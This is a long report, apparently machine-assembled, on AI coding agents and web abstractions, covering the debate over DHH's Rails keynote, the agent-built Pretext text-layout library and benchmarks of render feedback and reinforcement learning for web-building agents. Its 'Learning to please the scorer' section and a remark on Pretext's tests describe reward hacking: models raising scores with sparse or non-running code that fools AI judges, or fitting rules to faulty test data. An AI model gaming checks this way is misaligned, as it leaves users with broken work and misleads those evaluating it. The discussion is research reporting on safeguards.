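Tagwerker (2026), who was in the audience, recalls in *DHH, AI, and the Future of Rails* that DHH still called conventions a great fit for agents. The next day DHH said he would keep starting his new web applications in Rails, which qualifies Front-End Fire's report that he wouldn't necessarily recommend it. His doubts are mostly about which products should be web applications.

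HEY will still depend on abstractions. FastTube's *DHHが語る「手書きコードの終わり」とエージェント時代のRails* (2026), a machine-generated Japanese summary of the keynote, says that small teams used to rely on tools such as React Native because they couldn't maintain six separate native apps. 37signals is now trying to do without that kind of shared layer. Because the layer existed to save work, it is a good candidate for removal. But work on the six apps had begun only about a week before the keynote, so it was far too early to know how hard they would be to maintain.

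**Private frameworks.** The Front-End Fire hosts see a growing consensus that frameworks still matter, partly because agents would otherwise invent small ones to fill gaps in the web platform. An app without React still has to update the screen when its data changes, and the code that does this can easily become an undocumented framework used only by that app. Bien's design already includes about a hundred lines of state-management code. He could fairly reply that an agent can read all of it before each change, which it can't easily do with React. That works as long as the code stays small and every agent on the project uses it.

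37signals had trouble with this kind of consistency earlier in the year. According to FastTube, 37signals' designers used agents to build the last features of Basecamp 5, the company's project-management product. Each change looked plausible, but 20 or 30 of them together left the architecture full of holes, and the company went back to reviewing everything by hand. DHH now thinks this was the wrong conclusion and that a newer model, Fable, would probably have avoided the problem. He may be right, but 37signals didn't repeat the work with Fable, so this is a guess. Rails conventions didn't prevent the damage either, so a framework isn't enough by itself.

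DHH also questions how much harm duplicated code does. *Rails World 2026 DHHキーノートの日本語要約* (komagata, 2026), an AI-made summary of the same keynote, reports his view that developers should reassess the benefits of abstraction now that agents can easily correct duplicated code and keep the copies consistent. A shared component can also become a bottleneck when many agents need to change it at once. However, an agent has to find every copy before it can correct them all.

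If a framework's conventions set one usual place for a route and one usual way to connect a message to its author, an agent has fewer decisions to make and fewer chances to make them inconsistently. Ruby on Rails' *Robby Russell*, which announces another talk at Rails World, says that agents amplify the problems of projects with years of overlapping patterns and benefit projects with strong conventions.

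intertwingly's *Pencils Down, Notation Up* (2026), a response to the keynote by the programmer Sam Ruby, tries to put numbers on the advantage. Ruby compiled Campfire, a chat app from 37signals, from Rails into C, a much lower-level language. The Rails version comes to about 60,000 tokens, which an agent can read in one go. The C version comes to about 4 million. A feature called "boosts" appears on 20 lines of the Rails code and 1,220 lines of the C.

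Ruby concludes that the version a team keeps and edits should fit in an agent's context, say each thing once, preserve the intent and produce the same program every time. It also helps if the model has seen similar code before. These reasons hold even if no human reads the code, and they apply equally to layout rules, which state each relation once.

The comparison with C exaggerates the difference, though. As Ruby notes, the C count includes the compiled framework, and compiled output doesn't need to be short. An agent that wrote a chat app directly in Rust or plain JavaScript would probably produce far less code than the C count suggests. Ruby himself sees the logic of using Rust for HEY, because the new mail server can be checked against the old one.

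DHH expects agents to keep moving down, from Rust to assembler and then to microcode, the instructions inside the processor. On this view, the team keeps the prompt and regenerates the program, so nobody maintains the C. Ruby replies that a prompt would have to specify every route, validation and relation between pieces of data to reproduce Campfire and not just some chat app. "A prompt that precise is a program", he writes, and Rails is already a compact language for writing it. He also doesn't think speed is a reason to leave Rails, because a Rails reference app he compiled to Rust handled 85 to 140 times as many requests and used 96% less memory.

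If conventions help agents a lot, building an app should be cheaper with a framework than without one. Lawson had Claude Opus 5.5 build the same small Pokémon reference site with 12 set-ups, usually five times each, and checked all the results with the same tests.

| Set-up | Median cost | Range across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Hono with htmx | $2.67 | $2.23–3.19 |
| No framework | $2.98 | $2.24–3.37 |
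| Next.js (based on React) | $3.14 | $2.58–4.13 |
| SvelteKit | $4.28 | $3.59–4.65 |
| Angular | $4.97 | $3.19–6.82 |

The version without a framework came fourth of the 12, and its range overlaps heavily with Next.js's. Angular's figures come from only three runs, because two others failed to produce a working app. SvelteKit's cost may be partly due to its newness, since the agents read a migration guide on every run. For a simple site, then, choosing a light framework over none hardly affects the cost, but some frameworks are clearly more expensive. This is weak evidence against the claim that conventions save agents effort. But Lawson's agents built a new site with little interactivity, and conventions should help most when an agent changes a large app that other agents wrote.

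### The questions of fact

Some of this dispute is about taste, or about how much risk a team will accept. The rest depends on questions that experiments could answer:

1. **How much does an agent's work improve when it sees the rendered result?** The case for bypassing a layer relies on this loop to catch mistakes that the layer would have prevented.
2. **Can an agent tell a faulty screen from a sound one?** It has to find real faults without raising many false alarms. If it can't, developers need the deterministic checks that Fatbobman recommends, whichever layer they use.
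3. **How many screens, languages and text sizes does an agent have to check?** If a few renderings reliably predict the rest, fixed coordinates become more practical. If they don't, a general rule is much safer.
4. **Can agents write layout code that works as reliably as the browser's?** Dropping React doesn't require this, but dropping flexbox does.
5. **Do agents make fewer mistakes when they change well-structured code?** Ruby's comparison suggests that they should, but he counted tokens and lines, not mistakes.
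6. **How much of the code do people need to understand?** DHH judges his Rust programs from the outside, as a business owner judges software from a hired team. Tagwerker wants someone who understands the system to be there when it fails.

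## Pretext, a text layout library built outside CSS with AI agents

Pretext is a JavaScript library that calculates where lines of text will break, and therefore how tall a paragraph will be, without making the browser lay out the page. Web developers normally rely on CSS for this. Cheng Lou, a former member of React's core team, wrote the library with the agents Claude Code and Codex and released it in March 2026. It is an example of agents helping to replace part of a layout system.

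### The cost of measuring text

A chat app with thousands of messages usually renders only the ones on the screen, but it needs the heights of the others to place them and size the scrollbar. The usual way to get a message's height is to put it on the page and measure it. If anything on the page has changed, the browser has to stop and recompute the layout before returning the height. Odell (2026) explains in *You're Looking at the Wrong Pretext Demo* that measuring 500 messages this way can force 500 such pauses. A program can avoid most of them by making all its changes before reading any heights, but then components that would otherwise each measure their own text have to coordinate.

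Pretext gets around this with the canvas, because a browser can measure text for a canvas without laying out the page. Lou's README, *Pretext*, divides the work between two functions. The first, prepare(), splits the text into pieces (mostly words), measures each piece once and stores the widths. The second, layout(), takes a column width and a line height and finds the line breaks by arithmetic. It keeps adding words to a line as long as

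width of the words + width of the spaces between them ≤ column width

and starts a new line when the next word would no longer fit.

Suppose the message "Meet me at the station tonight" has spaces 4 pixels wide and lines 20 pixels high, and prepare() has measured its words as 36, 24, 14, 24, 50 and 52 pixels wide.

| Column width | Lines | Line widths | Height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | Meet me at the / station tonight | 110, 106 | 40 |
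| 80 | Meet me / at the / station / tonight | 64, 42, 50, 52 | 80 |

In the wide column, which is 120 pixels across, "station" would bring the first line to 164 pixels, so it moves to the next line. In the narrow column, which is 80 pixels across, "at" would bring the first line to 82 pixels, so it doesn't fit. Pretext doesn't measure any word again for the narrow column. It can also report that the widest line in the wide column is 110 pixels, so a chat bubble around the message could be 10 pixels narrower without changing the line breaks.

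An error of 2 pixels often changes nothing, but in this narrow column it can make the predicted line count wrong. If the canvas had measured "at" as 12 pixels instead of 14, "Meet me at" would seem to fit, and Pretext would predict three lines. The browser would draw four, and the last would run into the next message.

### How much faster it is

*Current Status*, a project file, gives timings from late March for a batch of texts (500, according to Odell). "Batched" means the program reads all the heights together, and "interleaved" means it alternates between changing the page and reading from it.

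| Browser | prepare(), once | layout(), per width | Browser layout, batched | Browser layout, interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 18.85 ms | 0.09 ms | 4.05 ms | 43.50 ms |
| Safari | 18.00 ms | 0.12 ms | 87.00 ms | 149.00 ms |

Dividing 43.50 by 0.09 gives a speed-up of about 480, close to the figure of 500 that circulated at the launch. Lou himself called that comparison "unfair", Odell reports, because it leaves out the cost of prepare(). It also sets Pretext against the slowest way of using the browser. Against batched reads in Chrome, and assuming that every new width costs the same, the times for n column widths are:

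Pretext: 18.85 + 0.09n

Browser: 4.05n

For a single width, Pretext takes 18.94 milliseconds, more than four times as long as the browser, but its total time is lower from the fifth width on. Dragging the edge of a window might produce a hundred widths, which take Pretext about 28 milliseconds in total and the browser 405. In Safari, Pretext is faster from the first width.

The library is therefore most useful when an app lays out the same text repeatedly. For text measured only once, other tools may work better. On Hacker News, the developer of uWrap, a library for estimating row heights in very large tables, reported 80 milliseconds for plain ASCII text, compared with 2,200 for Pretext. But uWrap handles only Latin characters, and most of the difficulty in Pretext comes from other kinds of text.

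### The browser as oracle

In a post that Willison (2026) quotes in *Pretext*, Lou says he showed the two agents the browsers' "ground truth" and had them measure and revise at every significant column width for weeks. *How Pretext Shows a New AI-Powered Paradigm for Frontend Development* (ExplainThis, 2026) explains that a test compares Pretext's output with what the browser draws, and an agent revises the algorithm whenever a case fails. According to documentation on Mintlify, a prediction passes if it gives the same number of lines as the browser.

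The browser thus served as a reference implementation, as the trusted programs did in the megakernel project. It also met Sul and Ré's condition that an oracle must remain available after the layer is gone, because Pretext left the browser's own layout code in place.

The project's standard test combines 30 texts, 4 fonts, 8 font sizes and 8 column widths, for a total of 7,680 cases. *Current Status* reports that Pretext matched Chrome, Safari and Firefox on all of them. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the agents had been revising the code against such cases until they passed, and *Current Status* describes the test mainly as a guard against new faults. Longer texts are a harder check. Willison reports that the early tests used the whole of *The Great Gatsby*, and that Lou later added long public-domain documents in Thai, Chinese, Korean, Japanese, Arabic and other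 languages.

The agents had earlier work to build on. Lou's README credits the basic design, including canvas measurement, to a prototype that Sebastian Markbåge began in the previous decade, and Odell says Lou worked on that prototype at Meta. Lou also gave the agents a lot of written guidance. A file list in Lou's *pretext* from late March shows a 16.5-kilobyte instruction file for agents, nearly twice the size of the README.

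The project's *Research Log* shows how much judgement the loop still required. Adding up the widths of separate words is slightly inaccurate, because neighbouring characters can affect each other. The log records several elaborate corrections that failed, such as rescaling every width or adjusting each pair of neighbouring pieces. Simple rules about language worked better, such as attaching a full stop to the word before it so that the canvas measures the two together.

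A failed case also doesn't show what caused it. *Miss Taxonomy*, another of the project's files, tells investigators to rule out a faulty test text or measuring tool before blaming the algorithm. The source of the Lao test text, for example, had line breaks left over from a printed document, so the project dropped the text instead of writing rules to fit it. An agent told only to make every test pass might well have written those rules.

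### Where the predictions fail

Some failures came from the browser, because its canvas and page layout don't always match. On a Mac, the name "system-ui" stands for Apple's system font, but the canvas and the page can use different versions of it. The *Research Log* found that the text widths matched at 13 and 15 pixels but differed by 14.5% at 14. Lou advises naming a specific font instead.

Emoji had a similar problem. A Mozilla bug report gives measurements from Chrome on a Mac in which emoji smaller than 24 pixels were 2 to 5 pixels wider on the canvas than on the page. Pretext corrects for this by measuring an emoji in the DOM once for each font and storing the difference, so it still sometimes needs the DOM.

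Other mismatches may be impossible to fix with this design. In late March, Pretext still got some line breaks wrong in long Chinese and Japanese texts in Chrome, and in Urdu and Myanmar texts in both Chrome and Safari. For Myanmar, the obvious fixes improved one browser and made another worse. In some Japanese fonts, the width of a punctuation mark depends on the characters next to it, and the *Research Log* concludes that adding up separately measured widths has an "exactness ceiling".

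The oracle also depends on its environment. In April Lou tried running the tests in headless Chrome, which has no visible window. *Add optional Playwright Chrome correctness driver* (Lou, 2026) reports that the results differed from the stored ones until he fixed the screen size and pixel density, and then they all matched. In the notation R(code, environment), a change in the environment had looked like a fault in the code. The browser can change too. Mozilla's *Sync PR 58386* records a Chromium update to how the canvas measures text at small sizes, a measurement Pretext relies on.

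The tests also covered only line breaks, so nearly perfect agreement on those didn't ensure that a page built with the library would fit on a phone. HackerNoon's *pretext does what css cant measuring text before the dom even exists* reports that some visitors at the launch found text cut off on Lou's demonstration page, and that one called the mobile version "fully and completely broken".

### What Pretext replaces

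Pretext takes over a narrow part of the browser's work. The browser still measures the words. When Pretext is used as Odell recommends, the browser also draws the text as ordinary DOM elements, so people can select it, translate it and hear it through a screen reader. The demonstrations that made the library famous, including one in which a dragon parts the text, mostly draw on a canvas, where people can't do these things unless the developer rebuilds the support for them. VentureBeat (2026) praises Pretext but warns that teams who move layout into their own code become responsible for the accessibility that browsers used to provide.

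Lou wants more than faster chat apps. According to VentureBeat, he thinks the web is stuck with the idea of a document format, and he wants layout to be a set of functions developers can control instead of a closed process inside the browser. Pretext gives developers that control over lines of text. For instance, they can route a paragraph around a moving shape by giving each line a different width.

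But those functions are an abstraction too. Someone who calls layout() supplies a column width and gets back a height, without knowing how Thai separates words or how Safari treats a soft hyphen. An agent building a chat app can use the same two calls instead of spending weeks comparing Arabic line breaks, so the agents' lower-level work saves effort for other agents as well as for people.

The case is good evidence that agents can help an expert reproduce a well-defined part of a layout system when the original is available to check every answer. Applying this approach to ordinary interfaces is much harder. Pretext can predict that a longer label will wrap inside the Send button, but it has no rule that keeps the button 16 pixels from the edge or makes the title take up less space. Lou's README suggests that developers could write their own version of flexbox on top of Pretext. They could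 test a faithful copy against the browser, but a new design would have no existing implementation to check against.

### The library since the spring

Lou kept correcting the line breaks after the launch. Pretext's *Changelog* (2026) lists six further releases by 22 April, the last of which fixed the placement of opening brackets after Chinese, Japanese and Korean text. The list of known limits also grew, and by late November Lou warned in the README, now titled *pretext*, that the page's language, the zoom level and the loading of fonts could all make a prediction wrong. If someone has set a minimum font size in Chrome or Firefox, the browser draws the text at that larger size while Pretext measures it at the size the app set. Lou advises developers to check in their own browser that an element's drawn height matches the prediction.

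These limits affect one of the uses that most interests agent developers. Both versions of the README suggest using Pretext during development, "especially now with AI", to check without a browser that a button's label stays on one line. A test could try the Send button's label in twenty languages almost instantly. However, Pretext can't measure text without a canvas, so a developer who runs it outside a browser has to supply the word widths. The November README calls the result only an estimate of what a browser would draw. The estimate can help catch problems early, but a label that fits by only 2 pixels still needs to be checked in a browser.

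There is little public evidence that Pretext is used in production. The clearest sign of adoption is TanStack's *Text Measurement with Pretext*, a guide for TanStack Virtual, a library that displays long lists. It recommends Pretext for chat logs, comments and other rows whose height depends mostly on wrapped text. For rows with images, embedded content or arbitrary CSS layout, it tells developers to keep measuring the page. TanStack Virtual still positions the rows itself. The guide shows that another project considers Pretext useful, but not how many apps depend on it. Outside the web, hexdrinker (2026) released a version for phone apps on 31 March that uses the text engines of iOS and Android.

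CSS may be catching up with one of the library's best-known features, shrinking a box to fit several lines of wrapped text. Lou's README said that the web had no way to do this. In September, Shaw (2026) described a method in *Shrink-wrap Text with `position-anchor`* that uses a new CSS feature to apply one element's size and position values to another.

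## Whether seeing the rendered page improves what agents build

The agents that built Pretext could check every line break against the browser's own. An agent building an ordinary page usually has only a screenshot, and has to work out from it what is wrong. Several research groups have measured how much this kind of feedback helps. Their agents wrote normal web code or used a standard desktop toolkit, so the results show what render feedback adds when an agent still has a layout system. None of the experiments tested whether feedback could make up for not having one.

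### Seeing the target and seeing the result

*AnimWeb-Bench* (November 2026) tests agents on 124 animated pages from a web design showcase. The agent receives a recording of a page, about six seconds long on average, along with the page's images, and has to write a single HTML file that looks and moves the same way. A program then records the agent's page and compares the two recordings. Four measures compare structure, text, colour and overall visual similarity at moments when the page has settled. Four more follow each moving element and compare its position, size, velocity and appearance with the original's.

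Each measure runs from 0 to 1. For velocity, the score at a given moment is

½ (cos θ + slower speed ÷ faster speed)

where θ is the angle between the two directions of movement, and a negative result counts as 0. If the Send button slid into place in the right direction but at half the right speed, it would score ½ (1 + ½) = 0.75. If it didn't slide at all, it would score 0. The measures agree fairly well with human judgement, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.74 across 400 comparisons.

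The main experiment used the agent Codex with the model GPT-5.6 Sol. Each row of the table adds something to the previous row, and the percentages show the change from the previous row.

| What Codex could see | Static measures | Animation measures |
|---|---|---|
| The video | Starting point | Starting point |
| Also each extracted frame at full size | +7.3% to +22.0% | +11.6% to +15.6% |
| Also recordings of its own page | −0.3% to +2.5% | +4.0% to +7.0% |

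These are relative changes, so a 7% gain on a score of 0.36 adds only about 0.025.

Most of the improvement came from seeing the target's frames at full size. Given only the video, Codex often tiled small copies of the frames into one image and worked from that. It did worse on seven of the eight measures than GPT-5.6 Sol did in a single pass without the agent. Instructing Codex to open each frame at full size more than made up for this. Seeing its own rendered page then helped Codex with motion but hardly changed the static appearance. *AnimWeb-Bench* suggests that this is because motion errors are hard to detect from code alone.

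The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of render feedback. Codex also did more work with that feedback, since it could record, compare and revise its page several times, and no control group did as much work without seeing the page. The experiment tested only one agent, which already had the full-size frames.

Two other agents, Claude Code and Qwen Code, did better with the video than with two still frames per second. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, beat the same model's single pass by 7.9% to 21.7% on all eight measures when it had the video, but did worse than the single pass on all eight when it had the stills. An agent with the video can take more frames around a fast transition, which fixed stills may miss.

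### Measurements instead of screenshots

A screenshot may show that something is wrong, but the agent still has to work out what, by how much and which line of code to change. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LiveWorkspace*, describe a system that supplies this information. It has four parts:

- **The target state** is a structured description of how the page should look. It lists the visible elements with their positions, sizes, text and colours, and records how they form groups, rows, columns and grids. A language model works out the groups from the design image, and ordinary image-processing tools measure the rest.
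- **The current state** is the same kind of description for the page the agent has built, which the system reads from the browser.
- **The difference** is a list of mismatches between the two states, with both values for each.
- **The source link** connects each element on the screen to the code that probably produced it.

On one test page, the system reported that a container's left edge was at 87 pixels instead of 51, so the agent didn't have to estimate the 36-pixel difference by comparing two pictures. But the system only reports an element's position as wrong if its centre is more than 12 pixels out of place, so the Send button could sit 6 pixels from the edge instead of 16 and pass that position check.

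The November 2026 tests used GPT-5.2, a model from 2025, on two collections of web pages. Each score is out of 100 and is the average of five measures of how closely the rendered page matches the original.

| Set-up | Design2Code | ScreenBench |
|---|---|---|
| One call to GPT-5.2 | 91.2 | 80.7 |
| Extra calls, with screenshot feedback | 91.8 | 81.2 |
| Structured states and differences | 93.6 | 83.2 |

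The two multi-call versions had the same budget of two calls for a first draft and up to three rounds of repair. Extra calls and screenshots together added 0.6 points on Design2Code, and the structured method added another 1.8. Much of that gain came from more accurate colours, which a program can measure exactly but a model has to estimate from an image.

Part of the gain came from the first draft, before the agent saw any output of its own. On the same Design2Code pages, a first draft written from the target state scored 92.3. The full system scored 2.4 points higher than a single call, with about 1.1 points gained in the draft and 1.3 during repair. The gain from the draft was larger in a separate control on 50 pages. With two calls each and no repair, GPT-5.2 scored 91.13 when it worked from its own written description of the design and 94.53 when it worked from the target state.

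Better measurement of the target could help more. Xiao and colleagues also built a target state from the original page in the browser instead of from its picture, which removes most of the guesswork. The first draft then scored 97.1. The score fell to 62.5 when they removed the positions, sizes, text and colours from this description, and to 91.2 when they removed only the layout relations, such as rows, grids and gaps. GPT-5.2 could evidently rebuild most of a page at one size without the layout relations, so a high score on this test is little evidence that an agent understands how the layout should behave.

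**Repair.** In another experiment, every version started from the same draft, which scored 91.2, and had one round to improve it.

| What GPT-5.2 received | Faults repaired | New faulty elements per page | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | 34.0% | 14.6 | 91.6 |
| Target and current states | 11.8% | 2.4 | 90.0 |
| Both states and the difference | 46.3% | 4.9 | 91.9 |
| All of these and the source link | 53.8% | 5.1 | 93.1 |

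With a screenshot, GPT-5.2 fixed a third of the faults but damaged so much else that the score barely changed. When it was given two complete descriptions without a list of their differences, the page ended up with a lower score than it started with. GPT-5.2 seems to have been poor at finding mismatches between two long descriptions but fairly good at fixing them once the system pointed them out.

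The counts of repaired and new faults favour the structured method somewhat, because they use the same definition of a fault as the list the agent received. The final score is the fairer comparison because it comes from Design2Code's separate evaluator. On that score, the structured method beat a screenshot by 1.5 points.

The source link helped even though it was often wrong. In a manual check of 250 elements, it led 73% of the time to a place where someone could make the intended change.

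### Operating the interface

Neither experiment required the agent to click anything. *Coding with Eyes* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents 984 tasks based on Linux desktop apps. The agent gets screenshots of an app and written instructions, and has to build a working version with PySide6, a Python toolkit for interfaces. A script then clicks buttons, enters text and checks for the expected elements, colours and layout. An app passes only if it gets through every step, about nine on average.

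VF-Coder has three agents: one plans the work, another runs the app and operates it from screenshots, and the third changes the code. In results from April 2026 with the model Gemini 3 Flash, the system's visual parts were removed to see what each contributed.

| Set-up with Gemini 3 Flash | Apps that pass | Cost per app |
|---|---|---|
| One call | 21.68% | $0.01 |
| Agents with text feedback only | 24.79% | $0.14 |
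| Agents that can see the app while finding faults | 27.64% | $0.20 |
| Agents that also see the fault while fixing it | 28.29% | $0.21 |

The whole system raised the pass rate by 6.6 percentage points, but nearly half of that came from running and revising the code without seeing the app. Seeing the app added the other 3.5 points, or about 34 more apps out of 984, and almost all of this gain came from finding faults. Once the operating agent had described a fault in words, giving the fixing agent a screenshot helped very little, although it made the finished apps look somewhat more like the originals.

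Text feedback works well for fixing crashes. A quarter of the apps generated in a single call failed to start. Cursor's command-line agent, working only from text, cut that to 1.6%. VF-Coder's rate was higher, at 4.5%, but fewer of Cursor's apps passed the whole test. An error message is usually enough to fix an app that won't open, but the text output may not show that two controls overlap.

Access to screenshots doesn't guarantee a large gain. In a manual test on 80 of the apps, Kimi K2.5 passed 16.25% by itself, 18.75% with its developers' own feature for debugging apps from screenshots, and 25% with VF-Coder. The sample is small, so the last two figures differ by only five apps.

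Guo and colleagues built a rendering loop that replays a set of user actions on each version of a page. In September 2026, they tested it on IWR-Bench, a set of 113 tasks that each require a model to rebuild a website from a recording of someone using it. The final score combines how many actions work with how closely the page matches the original.

| Model writing the code | One attempt | With the loop | Gain |
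|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 55.6 | 65.9 | 10.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.7 | 63.0 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.4 | 50.3 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B with extra training | 42.8 | 57.5 | 14.7 |

Kimi K2.6, a much larger model than Qwen3.5-9B, wrote the suggested fixes in all these cases. The small model's gain therefore comes partly from a better model's suggestions. When the specially trained version of Qwen3.5-9B wrote the suggestions instead, the ordinary version gained 4.7 points, less than half as much. Kimi K2.6's own gain can't be explained this way, because it used its own suggestions.

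Guo and colleagues also built the loop up in stages for Qwen3.5-9B. The score was 45.5 when Kimi K2.6 suggested fixes without any results from the browser and Qwen rewrote the whole page each time. It rose to 47.1 when Qwen made small edits instead, to 48.6 when Kimi was also shown the results of running the page, and to 50.3 when each round started from the best version so far. The last two steps both depend on running the page, and they account for about 3.2 of the 9.9 points gained. Most of the gain came from Kimi's suggestions without browser results and the switch to small edits.

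The loop replayed actions from the same recording that the benchmark uses to judge the page, an advantage developers seldom have. The system never showed these actions to the model writing the code, but it used them to choose the best version. The gains were smaller on another benchmark, Interaction2Code, where the share of interactions that worked, for example, rose from 85.1% to 87.7%.

In both projects that counted rounds of looking at the rendered page, extra rounds soon added little. Guo and colleagues found that a fourth round added only about a tenth as much as the first. In a five-round test by Xiao and colleagues, the structured method raised the score from 90.7 to about 92.2 in one round and held it there, while the score with screenshot feedback fluctuated in later rounds. A version of the structured method that rebuilt the target state before each round finished lower, at 91.2.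 An agent apparently does better with one slightly inaccurate target than with a new interpretation of the design each round.

### Training on rendered results

Developers can also use rendered pages to train the model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program gives each attempt a score called the reward, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. *WebRenderBench* (2025) lists three common kinds of reward for rebuilding web pages: similarity to a target image, checks on whether the code is correct, and judgements by people or AI models.

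The systems from 2025 now matter mainly as early versions of these methods. *WebGen-Agent* (2025) rewarded each step with the sum of two scores, one for a screenshot and one from an agent that operated the site. *ReLook* (2025) had the model Qwen2.5-VL-72B score screenshots from several moments so it could also judge movement. If any required screenshot failed, the reward was zero. During training, the share of pages that rendered properly rose from about 40% to 80%. *UI2Code^N* (2025) got better results by ranking several attempts against one another than by scoring each separately.

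*WebCoder*, from October 2026, uses a checklist of requirements for each task. The reward is

G × (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₘvₘ)

where each v is the degree to which the site meets a requirement, from 0 to 1, and each w is the weight of that requirement. G is 1 if the project builds and renders, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that three requirements have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that the site meets the first two fully and the last one halfway. The reward is 0.9 if the site renders and nothing if it doesn't. Programs check whatever they can test directly, and a vision model judges qualities such as style.

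This training raised Qwen3.8-27B's score from 64.8 to 72.8 on Webdev-Bench, a set of 40 projects that the same team designed. On the interactive websites in Vision2Web, another benchmark, its score rose from 41.1 to 62.4, close to Claude Opus 4.8's 62.5.

The 21-point gain on Vision2Web came mostly from delivering a running site more often. The original model did so in 48.5% of the tasks and the trained model in 80.3%, and a missing site scored zero. Dividing the scores by these rates gives an average of about 85 per delivered site for the original model and about 78 for the trained model. The extra sites were probably harder, so the lower average doesn't show that training made the pages worse. The improvement in quality is clearer on Webdev-Bench, where the original model already delivered 95% of the projects.

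**Rewards for each step.** If the only reward comes at the end of a run, a useful edit gets the same credit as a harmful one that the agent later repaired. *Bowerbird* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) examined long runs by Qwen3.8-Max. Even among the runs that produced a successful full-stack site (one with its own server and data), 62.8% included an edit that broke something that already worked.

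Once a site runs, their method therefore scores each edit separately:

step reward = (checks passed after − checks passed before) ÷ total checks − cost

The penalty covers the extra turn and the text the model wrote. If a site has 20 checks and an edit makes three more pass but breaks one, the reward is 2/20 = 0.10 before the penalty. Looking at the page gets no direct reward because it doesn't change the site. However, each action also gets credit for the rewards that follow it, so looking is worthwhile if it leads to a good edit.

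The results on all three parts of Vision2Web, which cover static, interactive and full-stack sites, were:

| Version of the 124-billion-parameter model | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 57.7 |
| Trained on final results | 65.8 |
| Also with training examples chosen by step scores | 74.2 |
| Also with a playbook of proven strategies during training | 77.1 |
| Also with step rewards in reinforcement learning | 78.2 |

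The choice of examples made the biggest difference, and step rewards in the last stage added about one point. The final model also wrote 32% less text than the one trained only on final results.

Before training, the model viewed the page after its last edit in only 10.6% of its runs, even though it had a browser and could use it. Developers can't assume that an agent with a browser will check the final version of its work.

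During reinforcement learning, the trained model's score rose from 70.4 to 78.2, while the share of runs with four or more rounds of screenshots fell from 67.9% to 34.7%. The model had learned to skip repeated checks that didn't lead to better edits.

### Learning to please the scorer

A model may learn to raise its reward without improving the page as its developers intended. Zhang and colleagues call this problem, known as reward hacking, the central obstacle to reinforcement learning in this field.

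The effect depends on what the reward measures. *WebUIProof* (October 2026) reports that a model trained only on interaction tests tends to build sparse pages that work. Rewarding appearance alone makes pages look better but doesn't guarantee that they work. The most balanced results came from combining both rewards with a check that the project builds and runs.

Code that looks plausible but doesn't run can also fool an AI judge. *ReLook* and *WebCoder* block this, the easiest way to fool the judge, by giving such code no reward. Sun and colleagues needed a different safeguard because a new site often can't run until the agent has made many edits. A model estimates the site's progress from its code until the site first renders, when the measured score replaces the estimate.

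Suppose the estimates have risen from 0 to 0.8, but the first rendering passes only half the checks. The last edit before that rendering then receives 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. This brings the total credit for all the edits to 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, the share of checks the running site passed. Misleading code can therefore receive credit for a while, but the total has to match the result in the browser.

None of these safeguards makes an agent prefer a layout rule to a fixed coordinate, since both can earn the same reward when the reward depends on one picture. *UI2Code^N* includes one of the few direct checks of whether rewarding a model for visual match makes it use more hard-coded absolute positioning. The share of absolute positioning stayed low after training. This is reassuring, though it concerns a 2025 model and only one kind of brittle layout. A title with a fixed width of 240 pixels, for example,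 can cause similar trouble without absolute positioning.

A judge's preferences can also affect the final test. The vision model GLM-5V-Turbo helped compute the reward for *WebCoder*, and a different model from the same developer, GLM-5.3-Flash, graded the projects in Webdev-Bench. The two models could share some blind spots. Vision2Web isn't fully independent either. Two of its authors also worked on *WebCoder*, and its official set-up, which Sun and colleagues followed, uses GLM-5V-Turbo to check whether the sites work.

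### Render feedback compared with a better model

Teams that want better pages could also just switch models. The tests include enough single-attempt scores for a rough comparison.

| Test | Gain from the loop or agent system | Gain from another model in one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| *AnimWeb-Bench*, animation measures | 4–7% from render feedback (Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol) | 4–6% (GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol); 27–33% (GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra) |
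| Design2Code | 2.4 points (GPT-5.2) | 2.0 points (GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Linux desktop apps | 6.6 points, including 3.5 from sight (Gemini 3 Flash) | 5.3 points (Gemini 3 Flash to GPT-5.2) |
| IWR-Bench | 9.9 points (Qwen3.5-9B, advised by Kimi K2.6) | 15.3 points (Qwen3.5-9B to GPT-5.5) |

Render feedback helps about as much as a modest model upgrade, and a large upgrade can help several times more. Models are also improving quickly. In the Vision2Web tests by Sun and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, scored 57.6, and Claude Opus 4.8, from May, scored 76.1 with the same agent software. This 18.5-point gain is nearly as large as the 20.5 points their own model gained from all its training.

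The two kinds of improvement can add up, however. With both full-size frames and render feedback, Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol beat single passes by GPT-6 Sol on all eight measures and by Claude Fable 5.1 on six. Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 gained 7 to 10 points from the loop on IWR-Bench, so stronger models don't necessarily gain less. None of these experiments compared GPT-6 Astra with and without render feedback. It could gain less if its first attempts contain fewer visible faults, or more if it is better at using the feedback.

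The absolute scores also matter for the argument about abstractions, because an agent that works without a layout system has to catch nearly every mistake. The best version of VF-Coder still failed on more than 70% of the desktop apps. Gemini 3 Flash is well behind today's leading models, so current agents would probably fail on fewer. On Vision2Web, GPT-6 Astra scored 93.6 on static pages but 78.0 on full-stack sites, even though its agent could run and inspect them.

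### Working without a target image

The experiments that compare agents with and without sight of their work all supplied a picture or recording of the correct result. This probably makes the gains larger than they would be in ordinary development, because the agents only had to find differences from the target and didn't need to know what, for example, a good toolbar looks like.

When someone wants to edit a page, the target layout can be made from the existing page. Xiao and colleagues tested this on 100 small, artificial pages, with instructions that identified an element by its position on the screen, such as the bottom card. Their system measured the current page, changed its description to match the instruction and used the result as the target. GPT-5.2 completed 93% of the edits this way without altering the other cards, compared with 41% when it edited the code directly. The test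 strongly favoured measuring the page, because the cards were deliberately ordered differently in the code than on the screen. The difference would probably be smaller on pages whose code follows the visible order.

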